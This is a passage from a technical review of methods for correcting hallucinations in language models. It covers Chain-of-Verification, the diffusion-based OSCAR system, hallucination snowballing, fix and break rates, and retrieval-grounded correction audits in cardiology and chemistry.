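Waiting helps less when the answer is already finished. OSCAR freezes the words outside the span, so the only new information comes from the other words in the gap and from a retrieved passage. On TriviaQA, where the answers are short facts, Token-to-Mask raised accuracy only from 53.18 to 53.24. It also made no clear difference on Dream-7B or the base version of LLaDA-8B, neither of which was trained in correction.

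*Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues, 2023) describes a method for left-to-right models. The model writes a draft, writes questions to check it, answers them without seeing the draft, and then revises the draft. In one example, a list of politicians born in New York includes Hillary Clinton, but when asked separately "Where was Hillary Clinton born?", the model answers Chicago.

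They compared several versions on biographies written by Llama 65B, without retrieval:

| Version | FactScore | Facts per biography |
|---|---|---|
| Draft only | 55.9 | 16.6 |
| Questions answered with the draft in view | 60.8 | 12.8 |
| Each question answered without the draft | 63.7 | 11.7 |
| The same, plus a separate comparison with the draft | 71.4 | 12.3 |

Hiding the draft added 2.9 points, which supports the idea that a model is more likely to repeat an error when the draft is visible. Comparing the answers with the draft in a separate step added 7.7 points, so the model often had the right answer to a question but failed to detect that the draft contradicted it.

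Chain-of-Verification also removed more errors than it corrected. Multiplying the two columns gives roughly 9.3 supported and 7.3 unsupported facts per draft, against 8.8 and 3.5 in the best version. Unsupported facts fell by about half, but supported facts didn't rise. Correcting a span is harder than removing it because the model has to supply the right name as well as reject the wrong one.

The wording of a checking question can show the model the original error again. Dhuliawala and colleagues noticed that models tend to agree with whatever a yes-or-no question states, so "Did Joe Biden attend the University of Pennsylvania?" is a worse check than "Which university did Joe Biden attend?", even if the model can't see the draft. On a task that asked for lists of items from Wikipedia categories, 22% of the listed items were right when the model checked itself with open questions, and 19%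 when it used yes-or-no questions.

TIGER, from Zhao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Correction Can Amplify Hallucinations*, applies a similar separation to descriptions of images, audio and video. The model lists the facts in the source without seeing the draft, then lists the claims in the draft without seeing the source. TIGER scores each claim by

risk = (1 − support) + λ · conflict

where support measures how well the claim matches the facts from the source, conflict measures how strongly one of those facts contradicts it, and λ sets the weight of a contradiction. The model then rewrites the claims with the highest risk.

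Zhao and colleagues measured how often image captions mentioned objects that were not in the picture. The rate was 0.070 for the original captions and rose to 0.080 when the model criticized each caption while viewing it together with the picture. The original rate varied by about 0.008 between runs, so it is uncertain whether viewing them together did harm. Reading the picture and caption separately brought the rate back to 0.070, and ranking the claims by risk had a larger effect, lowering it to 0.050. TIGER hides the draft caption only during checking, and the model sees it again when rewriting.

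Another option is to leave the draft in view and warn the model that it is wrong. Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Contextual Drag* by giving models incorrect solutions to difficult reasoning problems and telling them to verify each one before writing their own. Accuracy typically fell by 10 to 20%, although the strongest models lost less. On one set of competition problems, GPT-5's score fell from 87.5 to 81.7, and the much smaller GPT-OSS-20B's fell from 51.9 to 18.8. On a number puzzle, the new solutions were also closer in structure to the wrong draft than solutions written from scratch were.

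Telling the models explicitly that the solution was wrong did not restore the lost accuracy on most tasks. It did on MMLU-Redux, which tests knowledge more than reasoning. A warning may therefore work better for a factual error, such as the wrong university, than for a wrong calculation, but this result comes from only one dataset, and the models had no retrieved passages.

Two studies suggest that models treat their own text differently from other text. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) found that models often failed to correct errors in their own output but corrected the same errors when they came from outside. This "blind spot" averaged 64.5% across models and was 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. Inserting a word such as "But" or "However" prompted some corrections. *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026) found that small code models made only local edits when they saw their failed program, and did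 better when they started again without it. Seeing the failed program hurt larger models less because their first attempts were better.

In *Return or Revise?* (2026), Kashani Motlagh, Gwinnup and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B a question, its own draft answer and five retrieved Wikipedia passages, and the model often returned the draft unchanged. They also had it answer from passages without seeing the draft. A system trained to choose between the draft and this independent answer was about two percentage points more accurate than one trained to choose between the draft and its revision. For OLMo, another open model, the advantage was about four points.

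But Llama was less accurate overall when it answered without seeing the draft than when it revised the draft. A draft can contain a right answer that the model would not find again, and hiding the draft can lose that answer. In this experiment, it worked better to get an answer without the draft and then decide whether to keep that answer or the draft's.

### The rest of the text fits the error

Masking the university's name does not hide other words that point to it. *Remask, Don't Replace* gives the example "I went to □ and visited the □ Tower", where the word in one gap strongly affects what the model predicts for the other. In a similar case in *Targeted Remasking* (2026), a wrong "Japan" in the context led the model to predict "Tokyo" with a probability of 0.91. If the model writes "Tokyo", "Japan" then looks right.

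Models often write this supporting text themselves. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) put 1,500 yes-or-no questions that are hard to answer without working through them to ChatGPT and GPT-4. Both models nearly always began with "Yes" or "No" and then justified that answer. For example, GPT-4 wrote that 9,677 is not prime because it equals 13 × 745, which is actually 9,685. When asked in a new conversation whether 13 is a factor of 9,677, GPT-4 answered no.

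Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-4 whether any senator from New Hampshire had attended the University of Pennsylvania. It answered yes and named John P. Hale, but when asked about Hale separately, it said he had attended Bowdoin. Overall, ChatGPT identified 67% of its false supporting claims as false when asked about them separately, and GPT-4 identified 87%. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the models made these claims to stay consistent with their opening answer, and called the effect hallucination snowballing.

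Telling the models to think step by step made them much more accurate, but it did not stop snowballing. When GPT-4 still got the answer wrong, about 95% of its responses contained a false claim that it could recognize as false when asked about it separately. A mistake in an early step had the same effect as a wrong "Yes" or "No".

Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, looked for the same pattern in long answers from Qwen3 models. In the smallest model, an unsupported claim was 1.08 times as likely after another unsupported claim as after a supported one. In a model with 8 billion parameters, it was 1.71 times as likely, although larger models made fewer unsupported claims overall. Errors could also cluster because some subjects are harder than others, even if one error did not lead to the next. Chakrabarti reduced this problem by comparing claims within answers that contained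 both supported and unsupported ones.

These later errors are harder to detect. Unsupported claims that directly followed another had 28% to 34% lower semantic entropy than the one that started the run, and they were almost four times as common. A detector based on uncertainty might therefore flag the university but miss the invented details about student life in Philadelphia. Those details would then stay in the answer and make the model more likely to generate the old name again. Chakrabarti did not test cross-chain entropy, so it is unknown whether OSCAR has the same weakness.

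### What happens after the first wrong fact changes

If later errors depend on an earlier one, correcting the earlier one should prevent some of them. Sadi and colleagues tested this in the second of their two studies. They asked each of three instruction-tuned models 200 questions from SimpleQA, a dataset of short questions about mostly obscure facts. Of the 600 answers, 128 stated a wrong fact and then made at least one claim that built on it. They removed 17 answers in which the model hedged or refused, leaving 111.

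For each answer, they cut the text at the wrong fact and had the model continue in one of two ways:

- after the correct fact;
- after a different wrong fact.

The question was also asked again with no previous answer shown. Two annotators, who did not know which version they were reading, counted the later claims that the reference contradicted or did not support.

Of the original answers, 92.5% had at least one later error. When the text continued from the correct fact instead, 48.1% did, and the average number of errors per answer fell from 1.70 to 0.75. The typical continuation had 28 or 29 words in every version, so shorter text does not explain the drop. The share of answers with a later error fell for all three models, but the drop was not statistically significant for GPT-OSS-120B, which supplied only 18 of the 111 answers.

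The different wrong fact worked about as well as the correct one. Among the 97 answers that the models continued, 54.6% had no later error after the correct fact and 60.8% had none after the different wrong fact. This difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.38). When asked the question separately, the models gave the right answer in only 2 of the 111 cases.

These results do not fit the 2023 study's explanation, in which an early mistake causes the model to make later ones that it has the knowledge to avoid. Sadi and colleagues offer two other explanations. A new fact of any kind may stop the model from elaborating on the old one. Alternatively, some of the later errors may have been unrelated to the first, and the new continuation may have contained fewer by chance. The second explanation is plausible because Sadi and colleagues chose answers in which the model had already elaborated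 on a mistake, so almost any second attempt might look better.

The models also had different tasks in the two studies. Zhang and colleagues asked them to judge a false supporting claim, while Sadi and colleagues asked for the right answer to the original question. A model may be able to reject "13 is a factor of 9,677" but not recall an obscure date. The 2 correct answers out of 111 show that the models rarely knew the main fact, but they don't show whether the models could have recognized the later claims as false.

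The most important difference for span correction is that Sadi and colleagues had the model rewrite everything after the replaced fact, while a system that edits one span leaves the later text unchanged. Even if such a system had perfectly corrected the first wrong fact in these answers, 92.5% of them would still have contained at least one later error. The figure would be much lower for ordinary answers, because only about a fifth of the 600 had a wrong fact with further claims built on it.

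Regenerating the later text would help, but almost half of the answers would still contain an error. The right fact also did not lead the models to the right details. If a system changes "Pennsylvania" to "Delaware" and lets the model rewrite the next paragraph, the model may invent new details about Delaware. The system needs separate evidence for those claims.

A clean continuation is also weak evidence that the correction was right, since models wrote equally clean text after a second wrong fact. A system therefore could not reliably confirm "Syracuse" by checking that the following sentences contained no errors.

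Sadi and colleagues used left-to-right models, so they could not test whether frozen later text causes a model to restore the old wording of a masked span. The "Tokyo" example suggests that it can, but a fair test would have to mask every later claim that depends on the span, not just the neighbouring tokens.

### The most confident choice is still wrong

Even with the old name hidden and no misleading words nearby, the model may still predict "Pennsylvania". This is probably common, because remasking often restores the same token. In one version of Token-to-Mask, only 1.2% of remasked positions ended up with a different token.

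A diffusion model's choice also depends on the order in which it fills the gap. Shah and colleagues compared several orders for OSCAR on LLaDA-8B. The scores are F1, and the average includes CommonsenseQA, which stayed at 85.4 throughout:

| Order | TriviaQA | HotpotQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 58.2 | 45.2 | 62.9 |
| Most confident position first, at every step | 56.8 | 43.1 | 61.8 |
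| Ordered by entropy | 59.4 | 44.7 | 63.2 |
| Random at every step | 61.2 | 47.3 | 64.6 |
| Half confident, half random | 64.8 | 49.8 | 66.7 |
| One confident step, then seven random | 68.9 | 52.7 | 69.0 |

The usual method, which always starts with the position the model is most confident about, gave worse results than leaving the answer alone. Shah and colleagues attribute this to early commitments. Once a diffusion model fills a position, every later prediction takes that token into account, so a wrong token can lead the model to choose surrounding words that form a consistent but false statement.

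The parallel chains disagreed more at wrong positions than at right ones, but the timing of this difference depended on the task. In factual questions it peaked early and persisted, while in summaries it grew midway through generation. This fits the idea that one early mistake can decide a factual answer, whereas errors in a summary develop as the model combines several pieces of information.

In OSCAR's best schedule, the confident first step is supposed to give the correction a stable starting point, and the random steps after it are supposed to keep the model from rebuilding the old error. This explanation is plausible but incomplete, because if confident early choices cause the problem, starting with one should do harm. Instead, it raised the average by 4.4 points over a fully random order. The model may be most confident about a harmless word, such as the "of" in "University of", which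 could guide the rest without determining the name. Shah and colleagues do not report which words the model filled first.

Old errors returning also cannot fully explain the low score for the usual order. If the model had restored every old word, the score would have stayed at 62.9. It fell to 61.8, so some refilled words matched the reference less well than the originals. The score therefore reflects both returning and new errors, which Shah and colleagues do not count separately.

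The order may have affected detection as well as refilling. The same comparison lists an AUROC for each order, rising from 0.541 for the most confident order to 0.639 for OSCAR's default. OSCAR flags spans before it refills them, so changing only the refill order should not affect error detection. Either the AUROC includes the effect of correction, or the order also changed how the model wrote the original eight chains. In the second case, the most confident order would have made the chains more alike, leaving OSCAR less disagreement to detect. Part of the 7.2-point difference between the worst and best orders would then come from better flags.

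Shah and colleagues also did not test two or three confident steps, or a confident step at the end. Their comparison appears to have used no retrieved passages. A passage that clearly names Delaware could make the right name the model's most confident choice, and then the usual order might work well.

### Neither the model nor the passage has the answer

Changing the order in which the model fills in text cannot supply a fact the model never learned, which Shah and colleagues list among OSCAR's limitations. If the chains invent different names, OSCAR flags the span, but the model can only guess again.

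The 111 answers from SimpleQA are mostly examples of missing knowledge. Sadi and colleagues found the same in much smaller models. The 2.8-billion-parameter versions of Pythia and Mamba each answered only 3 of 200 SimpleQA questions correctly, and there were 182 questions that both got wrong. Both models were trained on the same data, so the facts were probably too rare in it for either to learn.

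Better checking cannot fill this gap if the checks draw on the same model memory as the draft, as Huang notes of Chain-of-Verification. Dhuliawala and colleagues found such a limit when they compared Chain-of-Verification, their method, with PerplexityAI, a commercial system that searches for evidence. Their method did better on common facts, but PerplexityAI did better on very rare ones.

Retrieval is the obvious remedy if the retrieved passage contains the right answer. Shah and colleagues do not report how often it did, so OSCAR's 3.4-point gain from retrieval combines cases where the passage supplied a missing fact with cases where it did nothing.

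If the retrieved passage covers only Biden's years in the Senate, preventing the model from writing "Pennsylvania" again could make things worse. The model might write "Syracuse" instead, which is also wrong, and the system would record a change. If the old error returns, it is at least clear that the correction did not work. It would be safer to search again with a different query and, if that fails, to weaken the claim or mark it as unresolved.

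### Which remedy fits which cause

Asking the model the flagged question without the draft or the surrounding text can help identify the cause. If the model answers "Delaware," it can produce the right name, and the draft or the surrounding text is probably bringing the error back. If it answers "Pennsylvania" every time, either it gives the wrong name a higher probability or it never learned the right one. The system can then check whether the passage names a university and, if it doesn't, search again for the evidence it needs.

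| Cause | Remedy | Tests with retrieved passages |
|---|---|---|
| The old answer is visible | Mask it, or answer the question without the draft | Whole short answers, by Kashani Motlagh and colleagues |
| The rest of the text fits the error | Rewrite the claims that depend on it, with evidence for each | None of the experiments above |
| The most confident choice is wrong | Change the refill order, or give the passage more weight | More weight for the passage, in short answers written from scratch |
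| The answer is missing | Search again, then weaken or mark the claim | OSCAR's gain of 3.4 points, not divided by whether the passage had the answer |

Rewriting dependent claims has the weakest evidence, although the results from SimpleQA suggest that it matters most in long answers. It would also lose part of the advantage of span correction, because each additional rewrite could damage something that was right. Only some claims need rewriting. If the error is about where Biden studied, for example, a description of his student life depends on it, but his later service in the Senate does not.

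The evidence for masking is stronger, but it comes mostly from mathematics problems, where the model can work out the answer from the question. If the error is a wrong university, however, the surrounding text may not determine the right one. OSCAR combines masks with retrieved passages, but Shah and colleagues did not compare it with a version that kept the old words visible.

A useful experiment would take flagged spans whose answers are known to be in the passage, then hide the old name, mask the dependent claims and change the refill order, one at a time and together. Counting how often the exact old words returned would separate these causes. F1 cannot do this because it gives zero to both "Pennsylvania" and "Syracuse", regardless of which one repeats the original error.

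## How many errors are fixed and how many are added

A method that rewrites doubtful text can correct errors, but it can also turn right statements into wrong ones. To measure both effects, researchers have to grade the same answers or claims before and after correction. Each item then has one of four outcomes:

| | Right after | Wrong after |
|---|---|---|
| Right before | still right | broken |
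| Wrong before | fixed | still wrong |

Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, derives two rates from these counts. The fix rate f is the share of wrong items that become right, and the break rate b is the share of right items that become wrong. If p is the share of items that were right to begin with, accuracy changes by

(1 − p) · f − p · b

Correction therefore raises accuracy only if the fix rate times the share wrong is greater than the break rate times the share right.

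Suppose a system fixes half of the wrong claims and breaks a tenth of the right ones. If 80 of 100 claims are right, it fixes 10 and breaks 8, a gain of 2. If 90 are right, it fixes 5 and breaks 9, a loss of 4. The two effects cancel at the break-even starting accuracy:

p = f ÷ (f + b)

For this system, the break-even point is 0.5 ÷ 0.6, or 83%.

The more accurate the original text, the higher the fix rate must be relative to the break rate for a method to improve accuracy. The fix rate has to be more than 3 times the break rate at a starting accuracy of 75%, and more than 19 times at 95%. At 95%, a method that breaks more than a nineteenth of the right items lowers accuracy even if it fixes every error.

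In one of Reitich's experiments, Llama 3.2 solved 500 arithmetic problems again after reading worked solutions by another model, Mistral. It fixed 32 of its 81 wrong answers (40%) and broke 114 of its 419 right ones (27%), so its accuracy fell from 83.8% to 67.4% even though the fix rate was higher than the break rate.

Accuracy scores show only the difference between the number of answers fixed and the number broken. Reitich cites a test in which GPT-4 reviewed its own answers to 200 mathematics problems and its score fell from 191 correct to 183. It may have broken 8 answers and fixed none, or broken 17 and fixed all 9 of its errors. Huang also warns that equal net gains can come from very different rates of fixing and breaking answers.

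A system that corrects only flagged text has to detect an error before it can repair it. *The Calibration Floor*, a 2026 paper on models that correct themselves without outside feedback, therefore splits each rate into two factors. The fix rate is the share of errors flagged times the share of those repaired, and the break rate is the share of correct items flagged times the share of those damaged.

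### OSCAR's fixed and broken answers

Shah and colleagues counted the answers that OSCAR fixed and broke for LLaDA-8B, with 500 questions from each dataset:

| | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|
| Right before | 255 | 185 |
| Wrong before | 245 | 315 |
| Fixed | 57 | 34 |
| Broken | 5 | 1 |
| Still wrong | 188 | 281 |
| Fix rate | 23.3% | 10.8% |
| Break rate | 2.0% | 0.5% |

OSCAR fixed far more answers than it broke, but most of the wrong answers stayed wrong: 77% on TriviaQA and 89% on HotpotQA.

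Shah and colleagues instead emphasize OSCAR's precision, which they describe as the share of corrected answers that improved. It was 91.9% on TriviaQA (57 of 62) and 97.1% on HotpotQA (34 of 35). These counts include only answers that changed from wrong to right or from right to wrong. They leave out answers that stayed wrong, including any where OSCAR replaced one wrong name with another, so a method could fix one answer, leave 300 wrong and still have a precision of 100%.

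The answers that stayed wrong could include some that OSCAR never edited, some where the model repeated the error, and some where it made a new one. Shah and colleagues do not count these cases separately, so the number of repeated errors is unknown.

The eight chains disagreed somewhere in 207 of the 245 wrong TriviaQA answers and 252 of the 315 wrong HotpotQA answers. If OSCAR flagged the error in all of these, it repaired 28% of the flagged errors on TriviaQA and 13% on HotpotQA. Some of the disagreement may have been about wording, in which case OSCAR flagged fewer errors and repaired a larger share of them. Still, judging by these counts, detection does not seem to have been the main obstacle.

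These counts do not measure correction with retrieved evidence. The F1 scores reported with them, 68.9 and 52.7, average 60.8, which is the score Shah and colleagues give for OSCAR without retrieval. On TriviaQA, 57 fixed and 5 broken answers give a net gain of 52 out of 500. This equals the 10.4-point rise in exact match, from 51.0 to 61.4. On HotpotQA, the net gain of 33 answers matches the rise from 37.0 to 43.6.

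Shah and colleagues don't report how many answers OSCAR with retrieval fixed or how many it broke. Retrieval may have led it to fix more answers but also break more, since a retrieved passage can mislead the model. Reitich found a large effect of this kind in programming. A model revising 357 programs that already passed their tests broke 28 of them, and it broke 100 when its input also included supporting material written by another model.

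For Dream-7B, Shah and colleagues report only accuracy. Exact match on TriviaQA rose from 42.0 to 53.8, or 59 more correct answers. OSCAR could have fixed 59 wrong answers and added no errors, or fixed as many as 269 and made all 210 originally correct answers wrong. The second case is very unlikely, but the scores do not rule it out.

### OSCAR's break-even point

With the TriviaQA rates for LLaDA, the break-even starting accuracy is

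0.233 ÷ (0.233 + 0.020) = 0.92

LLaDA started at 51% accuracy, so it had many wrong answers to fix. A model that started at 95% would have 475 right answers and 25 wrong ones. At the same rates, OSCAR would correct about 6 of the wrong answers and make about 9 of the right ones wrong, lowering accuracy by 0.7 points.

This calculation assumes that both rates stay the same as starting accuracy rises, which is unlikely. A larger share of a better model's errors may be confident ones, which would lower the fix rate. Its chains may also agree more often on right answers, which would lower the break rate. The true break-even point could therefore be higher or lower than 92%.

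The estimate also depends on only five broken answers. With ten, the break-even point would be 86%. On HotpotQA the break-even point is 95%, but that depends on a single broken answer, and a second would lower it to 91%.

### OSCAR's headline results

Shah and colleagues report that OSCAR reduced unsupported text by 41.1% on RAGTruth, where the answers are longer. FactScore rose by 0.072, equivalent to one more supported claim in a 14-claim answer. They do not report how many supported claims became unsupported, so the break rate for long answers is unknown.

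The conflicting FactScore gain of 0.148 may be due to a mislabelled table. The table lists 0.073 for four chains, which is almost the same as the main result for eight chains.

The paper's headline result for answer quality is an average F1 gain of 8.3 points across both models. This does not follow from its own table of results:

| | LLaDA-8B | Dream-7B |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | +10.7 | +10.7 |
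| HotpotQA | +7.5 | +7.3 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Average of all three | +6.1 | +6.0 |
| Average without CommonsenseQA | +9.1 | +9.0 |

No average of the results in the table equals 8.3. Shah and colleagues report a gain of 6.1 for LLaDA alone, so Dream would need a gain of 10.5 for the average to be 8.3. The improvement is not in doubt, but the separate results show its size more reliably than the headline figure.

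### The cardiology audit

Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid give a much fuller account of what happens when a system corrects claims with retrieved evidence in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (November 2026). They checked by hand every claim that their verifier had flagged in its first pass.

They wrote 160 questions about four guidelines from the European Society of Cardiology (ESC). Of these, 100 described a patient and 60 asked for facts such as thresholds. The system then worked as follows:

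1. GPT-5.4 answered each question from memory.
2. GPT-4.1-mini split the answer into claims and compared each claim about the guidelines with five retrieved passages.
3. If a passage contradicted a claim, GPT-5.4 rewrote the answer to fix it.
4. GPT-4.1-mini checked the new answer, and the loop continued for up to three rewrites.

The researchers ran the system three times with each of four retrieval settings, producing 1,920 final answers. In each run, all four settings started from the same original answers, so differences in the first check came mainly from retrieval.

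The verifier flagged 606 claims in that check. Only 284 contradicted the guidelines. Another 235 agreed with the guidelines, and the verifier had misjudged them. A further 50 were right according to another source, and 37 followed a different version of a guideline. The share of flags that were real errors was similar in all four settings:

| Retrieval setting | Flags | Real errors | Precision | Distinct errors found, of 59 |
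|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large passages | 141 | 63 | 44.7% | 42 |
| Small passages | 154 | 72 | 46.8% | 42 |
| Small passages from the right guideline | 157 | 71 | 45.2% | 43 |
| Small passages from the right section | 154 | 78 | 50.6% | 47 |

The large passages kept each table of recommendations whole, while the small ones separated the recommendations. Smaller passages exposed more errors but also led to more wrong flags. The best setting searched only the sections the researchers had used to write the question. A deployed system might not be able to identify the right section, so its precision could be lower.

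The 606 flags covered 160 distinct claims, because many concerned the same claim in different runs or settings. Of the 160 claims, 59 were real errors. About two-thirds of these errors were wrong numbers or recommendations that were too strong or too weak. Only six attributed invented content to a guideline.

A single run with one setting found 36% to 41% of the 59 errors, while three runs together found 71% to 80%. These figures overstate detection because the 59 errors include only those the verifier flagged at least once.

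### What happened to the flagged claims

The outcomes for real errors and for right claims that the verifier had misjudged were:

| Outcome | Real errors | Wrongly flagged claims |
|---|---|---|
| Right in the final answer | 38 | 18 |
| Weakened | 8 | 17 |
| Made wrong by rewriting | 4 | 15 |
| Kept unchanged | 1 | 12 |
| Still refuted after the last round | 6 | 8 |
| Different outcomes in different runs or settings | 2 | 5 |
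| Total | 59 | 75 |

The system corrected 64% of the real errors it found. It also introduced errors into 20% of the correct claims it had wrongly flagged, adding two errors for every five it fixed.

This 20% measures the damage to correct claims that the verifier wrongly flagged. The break rate in the formula would count all correct claims, including the many that the verifier accepted. When the rewriting model is told to fix a correct claim, it may change a correct number, make the claim vaguer, or leave it alone.

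Of the 18 distinct claims that were right according to another source, 11 also ended up weaker. This added no errors to the answers, but it made them less informative because the collection lacked the evidence for those claims.

### Did errors fall tenfold?

In most cases, the loop ended because the verifier no longer refuted anything. In the remaining answers, it still refuted 76 claims. The researchers found that 27 of these were right and 49 were real errors:

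- 26 were original errors that the system had failed to correct;
- 17 were errors that correction had introduced;
- 3 followed a different version of a guideline;
- 3 were other new errors.

Correction had therefore introduced 35% of the genuine errors that the verifier still refuted. The 49 errors were in 32 of the 1,920 final answers (1.7%).

The number of wrong claims fell from 284 to 49, about a sixfold reduction. Masimov and colleagues describe a reduction of roughly an order of magnitude, but they compare 284 wrong claims with 32 answers containing errors.

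The sixfold reduction does not count errors that the verifier accepted. To estimate these, the researchers had a doctor review 100 accepted claims without seeing the verdicts, and the doctor found five errors. In two answers, for example, the threshold for a fast heart rhythm was 175 beats per minute instead of the guideline's 170. After adjusting for how they had chosen the 100 claims, the researchers estimated that 3.2% of accepted claims were wrong, or 452 of 14,274, with a 95% interval from 95 to 963.

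None of these errors are in the 1.7%. If each of the 452 were in a different answer, about 24% of answers would contain one. They also change the estimate of how much the system helped:

| Wrong claims accepted by the verifier | Total before | Total after | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | 379 | 144 | 62% |
| 452 | 736 | 501 | 32% |
| 963 | 1,247 | 1,012 | 19% |

This calculation assumes that the accepted errors stayed in the answers and that rewriting left no other errors. The second assumption is probably too generous. The researchers linked 44 of the original flags to claims that rewriting had made wrong, but the final count includes only 17 errors from correction. The verifier probably accepted some of the others.

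A second verifier could prevent some of the harm from rewriting. The researchers had GPT-5.4 check the 606 flagged claims again, using the same passages. It also classified 383 of them as wrong, of which 234 were real errors. Flagging only the claims that both models classified as wrong would have raised precision from 47% to 61% and prevented about 20 of the 44 cases in which rewriting did harm, but it would have missed 50 real errors.

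GPT-5.4 also wrote the answers, so it may have repeated some of its own mistakes when judging them. The same doctor confirmed the real errors and reviewed the accepted claims, with no second medical opinion.

### Correcting claims from a database

Retrieval worked better when the evidence was a single exact value. *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (Polat, Kurban and colleagues, 2026) checked models' claims against scientific databases. If a value was wrong, the system gave the model the database value and asked again.

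They tested Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3-235B on three main types of claim. A molecular formula lists the atoms in a molecule, formation energy is the energy change when a material forms from its elements, and a space group describes the symmetry of a crystal:

| Type of claim | Claims compared | Fixed | Broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular formula | 444 | 86 | 6 |
| Formation energy | 369 | 45 | 18 |
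| Space group | 258 | 5 | 7 |

The system detected 82% of wrong formulas and repaired 97% of those. It also repaired at least 80% of the errors it detected in the other two types, but it detected only 19% of wrong formation energies. Polat and colleagues conclude that detection limits this kind of correction. OSCAR's results without retrieval suggest that repair is the limit instead, probably because the model had no database value to use and could only guess again.

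Polat and colleagues also tried a detector closer to OSCAR's, which flagged a value if eight answers disagreed. It raised the share of wrong formation energies detected to about 95%, but accuracy did not improve. The detector did not supply correct values, and only 46% of the regenerated values were right. It also flagged 94% of the formation energies that Claude Sonnet 5 had already got right.

Some of the changes in the table probably had nothing to do with correction. The system detected only about 22 (19%) of the models' roughly 116 wrong formation energies, yet 45 became right. Polat and colleagues compared one original answer with the majority result of three separate runs, so some answers may have changed by chance.

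OSCAR's counts may include a similar effect. Its "before" scores come from ordinary generation, but OSCAR edits one of eight chains written in random order. That chain may differ from the ordinary answer before any correction. In both experiments, regenerating the answers without correcting them would show how many changes to expect by chance.

### Checks that miss the final answer

Correcting a claim does not always improve the answer that depends on it. Polat and colleagues gave the same four models 52 tasks, such as calculating the mass of a substance from its formula. When the system checked only the formulas and other basic facts, the share of correct final answers fell from 83% to 80%, a difference that could be due to chance.

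Of the 205 flags the researchers examined, 203 had no bearing on the final answer, but each one still made the model rewrite its response. These rewrites made 8% of the correct answers wrong. When the system also calculated the final quantity from the database and checked it, it corrected 19 answers and made 5 wrong, and accuracy rose to 90%.

For an answer about Joe Biden's education, this suggests checking the university before a minor detail such as the name of a campus building. Wrongly flagging the detail would give the model another chance to introduce errors into the rest of the answer, unless the system froze that text, as OSCAR does.

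### Text that is already mostly right

Correction can help little when nearly everything is already right, as the formula predicts. In another of Polat and colleagues' tests, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 gave the right value for all 35 physical constants, and correction lowered their scores to 97% and 94%. In every case of harm, the system had flagged a right value. An outdated entry for one constant caused the harm, which disappeared when the researchers updated the entry.

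Carnerero-Cano and colleagues tested FactCorrector on 100 true claims that came with both supporting and conflicting evidence. Because the claims were already true, the method had no errors to fix and could only add them. As measured by a judge model, FactCorrector kept the meaning of 87% of the claims when it ran on Mixtral, 78% on Granite and 60% on Llama 3.3. Some claims whose meaning changed may still have been true, so the share made false could be lower than the remaining 13% to 40%.

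People also examined corrections to 30 answers, which had an average of 2.3 wrong claims and 4.4 right ones each. FactCorrector fixed 67.4% of the wrong claims (about 47) but failed to preserve 27.7% of the right ones (about 37). If every lost claim counts as broken, the break-even starting accuracy is 71%, slightly above the 66% at which these answers started. But a lost claim may just be missing from the new answer, which is less harmful than a false claim.

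FactCorrector changed the share of supported claims by at most 4% on history answers in which typically more than 89% of claims were already supported. Several competing methods lowered that share.

Wrong flags were also common in the repair experiment by Mulakkayala and colleagues. Their verifier flagged 2,584 of 6,921 claims from RAGTruth, but only 1,035 of those overlapped text that people had marked as unsupported, a precision of 40%. Flagging only the claims that the verifier rated least likely to be supported raised precision to 46%, but lowered the share of unsupported claims that were flagged from 86% to 79%.

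In answers where annotators had marked no errors, deletion removed an average of 2.7 claims from each answer it changed, and rewriting removed 1.3. Some of these claims may have been errors that the annotators missed.

### When a fix is only a change of format

A change in wording can look like a corrected fact. When Polat and colleagues first graded the physical constants, correction seemed to raise accuracy from 84% to 99%. They then read the answers marked wrong. In about 23 of 29 cases, the model had given the right value in scientific notation, but the grading program had dropped the exponent. Correction had only put the same value in a form the program could read. With a better program, accuracy was 95.0% before correction and 95.7% after.

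*The Calibration Floor* divides the change in accuracy into a part due to content and a part due to format. OSCAR's counts need the same check because they use exact match. An answer that changes from "Delaware, in Newark" to "Delaware" can count as fixed even though both name the same university.

However, most of OSCAR's fixes probably corrected wrong answers rather than just removing extra words. F1 gives partial credit for overlapping words, so it would have risen less than exact match if OSCAR had mainly removed extra words. On TriviaQA, F1 rose by 10.7 points and exact match by 10.4. Reading the 57 fixed answers would show whether most were real corrections.

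### Comparing the designs

The rates make it possible to compare methods that started from very different accuracies:

| System and task | Evidence | Fix rate | Break rate | Break-even accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSCAR, TriviaQA | None | 23% | 2.0% | 92% |
| OSCAR, HotpotQA | None | 11% | 0.5% | 95% |
| Polat and colleagues, formulas | Database value | 88% | 1.7% | 98% |
| Polat and colleagues, formation energies | Database value | 39% | 7.1% | 85% |
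| FactCorrector, long answers | Web pages | 67% | 28% | 71% |
| ARAM with LLaDA, Natural Questions | Retrieved documents | 26% | 24% | 52% |

The chemistry rates are approximate because the wrong claims were counted in slightly larger sets than the fixed and broken claims. The FactCorrector rate again includes every lost claim among the broken ones.

ARAM's break rate is 24%, much higher than the 2.2% Kim and Ye report, because their figure is a share of all answers rather than of right ones. Without documents, LLaDA answered only 91 questions (9.1%) correctly, and ARAM turned 22 of those answers wrong. Ordinary retrieval turned 51 of them wrong. Both methods still raised accuracy because LLaDA had so many wrong answers to fix. With a more accurate model, the same fix and break rates would have lowered accuracy.

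ARAM writes a whole new answer, while OSCAR freezes about four-fifths of the old one, which may explain part of the difference in break rates. But OSCAR's counts also come from a run without retrieval, so no retrieved passage could mislead the model. Hence, the available counts don't show how much freezing the text helped.

The comparison also depends on whether a study grades whole answers or individual claims. Vladika and colleagues' raters judged whole answers about cancer, so an answer could count as improved even if the system had made one of its claims worse. Masimov and colleagues followed each flagged claim separately, which exposed damage that a grade for the whole answer could hide.
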